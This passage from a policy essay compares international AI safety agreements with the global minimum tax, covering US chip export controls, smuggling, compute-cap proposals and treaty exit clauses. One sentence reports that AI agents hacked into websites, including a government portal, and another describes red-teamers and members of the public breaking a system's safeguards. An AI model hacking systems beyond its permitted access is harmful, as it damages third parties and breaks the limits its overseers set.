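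This is good evidence that the United States will make concessions when a country withholds something it can't quickly replace. However, China was seeking relief for its companies, and the United States only had to suspend a rule. Persuading the United States to limit its own AI industry would be much harder.

### Licensing data centres and services at home

A country can require licences for local data centres without other countries' agreement, just as it can impose a domestic top-up tax. But the licences would cover much less of the problem. If every country except the United States and China licensed its data centres, the licences would apply to about 18% of the world's AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe alone will have only about 5% in 2031. A developer that disliked the conditions could train its models in the United States.

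Licensing the services that companies sell would be more effective. A government could ban the sale of a model unless its developer had reported how it trained the model and let inspectors test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to aviation, where the United States and other countries influence safety standards worldwide by refusing to let in airlines that don't meet their own. They also note that countries that lag in technology can still fine companies like Google billions of dollars. The EU's AI Act already applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, even if it trains the model in America.

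The size of a country's market limits what the country can demand of AI developers. Suppose a developer expects to earn €600 million a year in profit from one country. It would probably accept tests that cost €100 million a year, but it would leave the country rather than give up a new model that would earn €5 billion a year elsewhere. The whole EU might be worth €3 billion a year to the same developer, enough to justify much more testing and disclosure, but not giving up the model. The developer might also sell an older model in Europe and the new one everywhere else.

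What happens abroad matters more for safety than for tax revenue. A country can collect tax on a company's local sales no matter what the company does abroad, but it gains less from barring a dangerous model, because someone elsewhere could still use that model to attack its computers.

The country would also face risks. Its businesses might have to use weaker models or unlicensed open-weight models. Washington could treat the licence as discrimination, as it treated the EU's fines on American technology companies, and respond with tariffs. It could also restrict chip exports, which could leave a country that licensed its data centres too strictly with few chips to put in them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that American control over chip production would allow the United States to cut off large projects abroad that it found threatening.

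The service licence looks the most durable of these options, because it needs no American cooperation and gives developers a commercial reason to comply. It can obtain information and testing from developers, but it is a weak substitute for a backstop when the aim is to stop a training run in the United States.

### When the country that refuses holds the controls

The US government can impose or lift its chip controls by itself, and has recently done both, whereas only other governments could switch off the tax backstop.

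The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put conditions on chip exports to countries that were not close allies. According to NIPP, an American security think tank, the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The US government later became willing to license exports to China of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. Exporters must show that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

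In November 2026 the United States tightened its policy again. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and for chips in data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also makes it harder for foreign manufacturers to produce advanced chips for designers that the US government has not approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the National Security Council and the Treasury, which had negotiated the tax exemption.

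The rule favours American companies, much as the tax deal did. They can generally receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Microsoft can therefore generally install chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian cloud company needs American permission to buy the same chips.

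In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to go further and pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would restrict sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. McGuire also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of an older but still sophisticated type of ASML lithography machine. ASML is Dutch, so an American law would limit what a Dutch company may sell to China. The US government objected to the undertaxed profits rule because it reached across borders in much the same way.

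### Smuggling and the limits of American control

Controls on AI chips can be hard to enforce even when they are easy to impose. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

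Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling into China vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity.

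Trade records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

Senators asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over whether it diverted chips to China. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, McGuire writes, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because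 it was Singaporean on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the company had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

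Rules based on a company's legal address have the same weakness in export control as in tax. A corporate group that can move its patents to the Cayman Islands on paper can also set up a company in Singapore to buy chips. Checking where the chips are would catch this better than checking paperwork, but governments would depend on Nvidia to build the location checks into its chips and software.

That dependence would be a serious problem for an international agreement. Suppose an agency in Geneva monitored large training runs with Nvidia's location software and the usage records of Amazon and Microsoft. If a new US president ordered the three companies to stop cooperating, the agency would lose most of its information, even if every other member stayed. No single government could have shut down the minimum tax like that. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify the same weakness in nonproliferation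 agreements, which rely on powerful states for enforcement and can collapse if those states ignore the rules.

Other members could reduce the risk by keeping their own registers, based on customs declarations and electricity use, and by requiring cloud companies to store usage records in the country, but they would still know little about data centres in the United States.

The United States' willingness to cooperate also depends on whom an agreement limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that powerful states support rules that preserve their technological lead more readily than rules that restrict their own development. The United States might well join an agreement to keep advanced chips from other countries but refuse one that capped its own training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes to halt the development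 of AI more capable than people, therefore makes the United States and China the founding members of its governing council.

Other suppliers could eventually weaken US control over AI chips, but their output is still small. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to about 1% by 2028. For the next few years, a country that lost access to American-designed chips would struggle to replace them.

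## Agreements that limit dangerous AI development

An AI safety agreement would commit states to limiting, testing or monitoring AI development to prevent serious harm. Researchers have drafted several since 2023, but governments have not adopted a cap on what their companies may build.

### What the proposals would require

Under the mildest proposals, governments would share tests and incident reports. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to block a release. An agreement could make such tests compulsory and oblige members to warn each other of incidents. Warnings would help even without limits on development, because incidents already cross borders. OpenAI's AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according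 to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

A cap on training computation goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, describes one. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on the same scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach the limit in about seven hours.

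To prevent secret training, members would allow clusters of more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) only in monitored facilities, at first with inspectors on site. At the same speed, a training run on 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned amount of computation, but only 18 days to reach the amount that requires approval.

Because better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed cap, Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what a few researchers have worked out on a whiteboard than to count chips. The proposal would also require the US to give up its lead in AI, and inspections could leak secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

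Two earlier plans take a similar approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips negotiate first and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. Members would receive technical support, while export controls would restrict other countries' access to advanced hardware.

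Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have an AI industry but do not lead the field, could instead act first. They could agree on common tests for any model sold in their markets, train inspectors and leave the agreement open for the United States and China to join. If the United States later changed its mind, a working system would be ready.

Nuclear treaties are a discouraging precedent. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has 95 signatories, Finke notes, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty covers 190 states, including the United States, Russia and China. Five nuclear powers joined partly because it let them keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. A coalition of middle powers could probably agree on a strict AI treaty faster than the United States and China could, but the treaty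 might restrict only countries that were not about to build the most dangerous systems.

The ozone treaties are more encouraging. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed its members to research, but binding cuts followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. An AI coalition could begin the same way, though Finke warns that AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

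### The American position in late 2026

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News has "globalist regulation". The first wording would rule out strict American laws as well as international ones, but the second leaves room for American laws, and so for an exemption that relies on them. In both versions Trump added that "we won't allow that to happen", which goes further than declining to take part. President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls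 for safety cooperation* (2026).

The United States had expressed this position before. In February 2025 it and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. That August Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Asia-Pacific ministers that the United States aimed to be "the global partner of choice" in AI (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios, 2025). In September he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

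A UN vote in late November 2026 is weaker evidence. A General Assembly committee passed a draft resolution on AI governance despite American and EU objections, with 79 countries in favor, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). But the draft was Russian, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports. It left out military uses. The EU has some of the world's strictest AI rules, so opposing this draft did not necessarily mean opposing regulation.

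The US has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

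After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent considered this compatible with competition and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. None of these agreements restricts what a company may train, but they show that the administration will discuss AI dangers with the country whose cooperation it most needs.

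Some American legislators want binding domestic rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The same month California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither measure caps development, but other countries could come to accept either one in place of international rules, as they accepted GILTI, the US minimum tax on foreign income, in place of parts of the global minimum tax.

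### What staying out costs the United States

Danny Werfel, who ran the US tax authority from March 2023 to January 2025, thinks the United States is about to repeat with AI the mistake it made in the global tax talks. In *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics* (Werfel, 2025), he argues that the country could not engage properly in those talks because Congress and the executive could not agree on concessions. Other countries began taxing American technology companies on their own, and Washington lost credibility in shaping the rules. When the UN announced a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, Werfel warned that other countries would write technical standards for American companies to follow, and that authoritarian governments could steer those standards towards surveillance.

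The United States won its tax exemption anyway, four months after Werfel's article appeared. This suggests that a government that can threaten others with tariffs can miss some meetings and still get what it wants.

Werfel can point out that, despite the exemption, American companies still pay European digital services taxes and domestic top-up taxes. But his own example of successful engagement worked because Washington had leverage, much as it did over the exemption. In 2010 Congress passed a law requiring foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts, and Werfel credits it with dozens of agreements and a wider system for exchanging bank data. Banks that refused faced a 30% tax on payments from the United States, and the United States never joined the wider system.

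His warning applies more strongly to AI safety than to tax. A tax exemption saves American companies money, but an exemption from safety rules would not protect Americans from a dangerous Chinese model. The United States needs China to accept limits for that, and will probably have to offer something in return.

China is offering other countries an alternative. Dawn reported that in late 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could be based in Shanghai. According to Asia Times (2026), China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These arrangements do not yet bind American companies, so the harm Werfel predicts is still mostly hypothetical.

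### Whether a cap can work without the leading developer

Each country that adopts the minimum tax raises some money from it, even if the United States stays out. But a single developer not covered by a cap on dangerous AI development may be enough to cause the harm the cap is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 how quickly others would catch up if some countries stopped development. The first row of the table follows from the American lead in AI.

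| Who stops | Time before someone moves past the current frontier |
|---|---|
| Every country except the United States | No delay |
| Only the United States | About six months, until a Chinese company catches up |
| The United States and China | Probably a couple of years |
| Every country | As long as the agreement lasts |

By this measure, a pause by the United States alone achieves more than a pause by all other countries combined. This is the main reason to think a cap would fail unless the United States joined, however many other countries signed it.

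A cap also has benefits besides delay. With fewer developers at the frontier, there would be fewer chances of an accident or a theft. American companies would also have less reason to rush if their Chinese rivals had stopped. They might use a longer lead to test their models more carefully, or they might go faster, and the other countries would have no say in that decision.

The first argument for American participation is that an AI catastrophe would harm Americans too, and possibly harm them first, since most of the computing power is in America. By contrast, when the United States refused the tax backstop, the lost revenue was mostly other countries' money. American governments have also accepted limits on their own most powerful technology when they were frightened enough. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three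 or higher, and later presidents signed arms treaties with intrusive inspections.

The companies may also be less hostile to agreements that limit AI development than they were to the tax. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

An example with invented numbers shows when this shared danger would be enough. Suppose a country gains 5 from continuing development, loses 5 if it falls behind a rival, and loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the United States and China both continue, 8% if only one does, and zero if both stop.

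| | China continues | China stops |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States continues** | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| **The United States stops** | −5 − 8 = −13 | 0 |

The numbers are the results for the United States, and China's are the same with the roles reversed. The United States loses less by continuing if China continues, but does best by stopping if China stops. An agreement to stop would therefore be self-enforcing, provided that each country could see that the other had stopped. Barrett's pollution treaty was less stable because a country could always gain by leaving a large group.

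If the risks are half as large, the agreement breaks down. The United States would get 5 − 4 = 1 by continuing after China had stopped, which is more than the zero it gets by stopping. With these payoffs, Washington would keep its promise only if it thought that continuing alone carried more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but Trump's description of AI as almost completely good suggests that his estimate is far lower. The United States could have a much stronger interest in joining an AI agreement than it had in joining the tax agreement, but only if its government believes in the danger.

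The model also includes only the two leading countries. If both stopped, a third country would eventually catch up, so they would have to bring in other potential developers or prevent them from building the same systems. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to be able to do this by offering incentives, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, directly disrupting other countries' projects. That may be realistic, but it would mean two powers enforcing limits on countries that had never agreed to them, which is what Washington objected to in the global minimum tax.

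As in tax, US retaliation would probably depend on what the coalition did to outsiders. If the middle powers capped only their own developers, they would give American companies an advantage, and Washington would have little reason to punish them. They could expect tariffs if they banned the sale of models that American companies had trained above the cap.

The members would then have to decide whether the ban was worth keeping. European governments gave up the undertaxed profits rule partly because it raised little money. A sales ban has higher stakes, since it concerns human survival, but it would protect Europeans very little if developers accepted the lost sales and kept training in Texas. The members might therefore abandon it under pressure, for much the same reason as they abandoned the tax rule.

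A treaty with a cap would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a cap set by presidential order could end with the next president, as Biden's reporting rule did. A tax agreement can recover from a few years of American absence because countries can still tax later profits, but if a dangerous model were trained during that gap, nobody could undo the training.

### An exemption for countries with their own safety rules

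Other governments accepted an American law as a substitute for the common tax rules, and they could do something similar for AI safety. Suppose 30 countries let a company sell a large model only if international inspectors had monitored its training. Under an exemption like the tax one, American developers could skip the inspection because American regulators had supervised the training. They would still have to pass each country's own tests for models sold there, just as American groups still pay domestic top-up taxes.

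This would remove Washington's strongest objection, that foreigners were regulating what American companies do in America. But it would require an American law worth recognising. Kenney attributes the tax exemption partly to the minimum tax the United States already had, and a federal law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could serve the same purpose for AI. California's law already includes a small version of the idea, since the state can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

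The tax tests would be a bad model for the details of an AI agreement. They average across a country's companies, which makes some sense for revenue but less for safety. If four American developers secure their models and a fifth does not, the fifth can still cause a catastrophe.

| | Real equivalence | Empty label |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every developer above a set size | Developers on average, or those that volunteer |
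| Stage | Training, internal use and release | Release only |
| After a failed test | The regulator can stop the project | The company publishes a report |
| Evidence | Foreign inspectors can examine it | The home government vouches for it |
| If the law becomes weaker | Recognition lapses unless members renew it | Recognition continues unless members agree to end it |

The last row may be the most important because the Inclusive Framework decides by consensus, so a country could help block the removal of its own exemption. If recognition instead expired every two years, that country would have to persuade the others that its law still worked.

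The EU's experience with personal data shows how an outside check can help. The European Commission twice accepted American protections for Europeans' data as adequate. The EU's highest court struck down both decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The rulings forced the governments to renegotiate the terms, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023.

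Aviation regulators also rely heavily on one another's safety certificates. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that the American regulator had delegated much of its assessment to Boeing. China and the EU could ground the aircraft in their own airspace, and they did so within days of the second crash, before the United States acted. They would have no such power over an AI training run in the United States, so a safety exemption would need stronger advance checks than aviation had.

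A simple way to judge recognition is to ask what the country had to change to get it. The United States could keep pooling its companies' foreign income and still qualify for the tax exemption. If members of an AI agreement wrote its safety tests to match what American law already required, an exemption might keep the United States formally in the agreement, but it would not make anyone safer.

### How an agreement would end

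Even governments that believe the danger is real may hesitate to join a cap they cannot leave. In a 2026 paper on this problem, Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training computation and must decide when to raise the limit. A "relaxation condition" is an event that would allow an increase, and a "termination condition" is one that would end the cap.

A good condition should reflect the real level of risk, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better measure of the risk, but governments could keep arguing about whether there has been enough. A period without AI accidents is easy enough to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident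 on purpose.

Tests of a model's safeguards are also less conclusive than they look. In an example Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it expire. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

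The notice period is meant to let members respond before a country outside the agreement catches up. It assumes that the country, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could resume development as the new centre opened. The notice period should be shorter if construction becomes faster. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

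This calculation shows how long a member can safely wait when an outsider threatens to catch up, but not how much warning the others need if the United States leaves. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A president who took office in January 2029 and gave notice the same day could restart American development in May, with most of the world's AI chips. The other members would have two months less warning than Russia had before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended. A longer notice period would protect them better but make the United States less likely to sign.

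The United States might not even need to withdraw. Its tax exemption will continue after the 2029 review unless the members agree to change it, so deadlock favours the United States. Under Finke's plan, deadlock after five years would end the cap, so a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could be enough to approve the next stage. If that subset had to include the United States, the country would have the same veto as in Pillar One. If US approval were not required, the other members could keep the cap in force, but it might no longer cover the United States, the leading developer.
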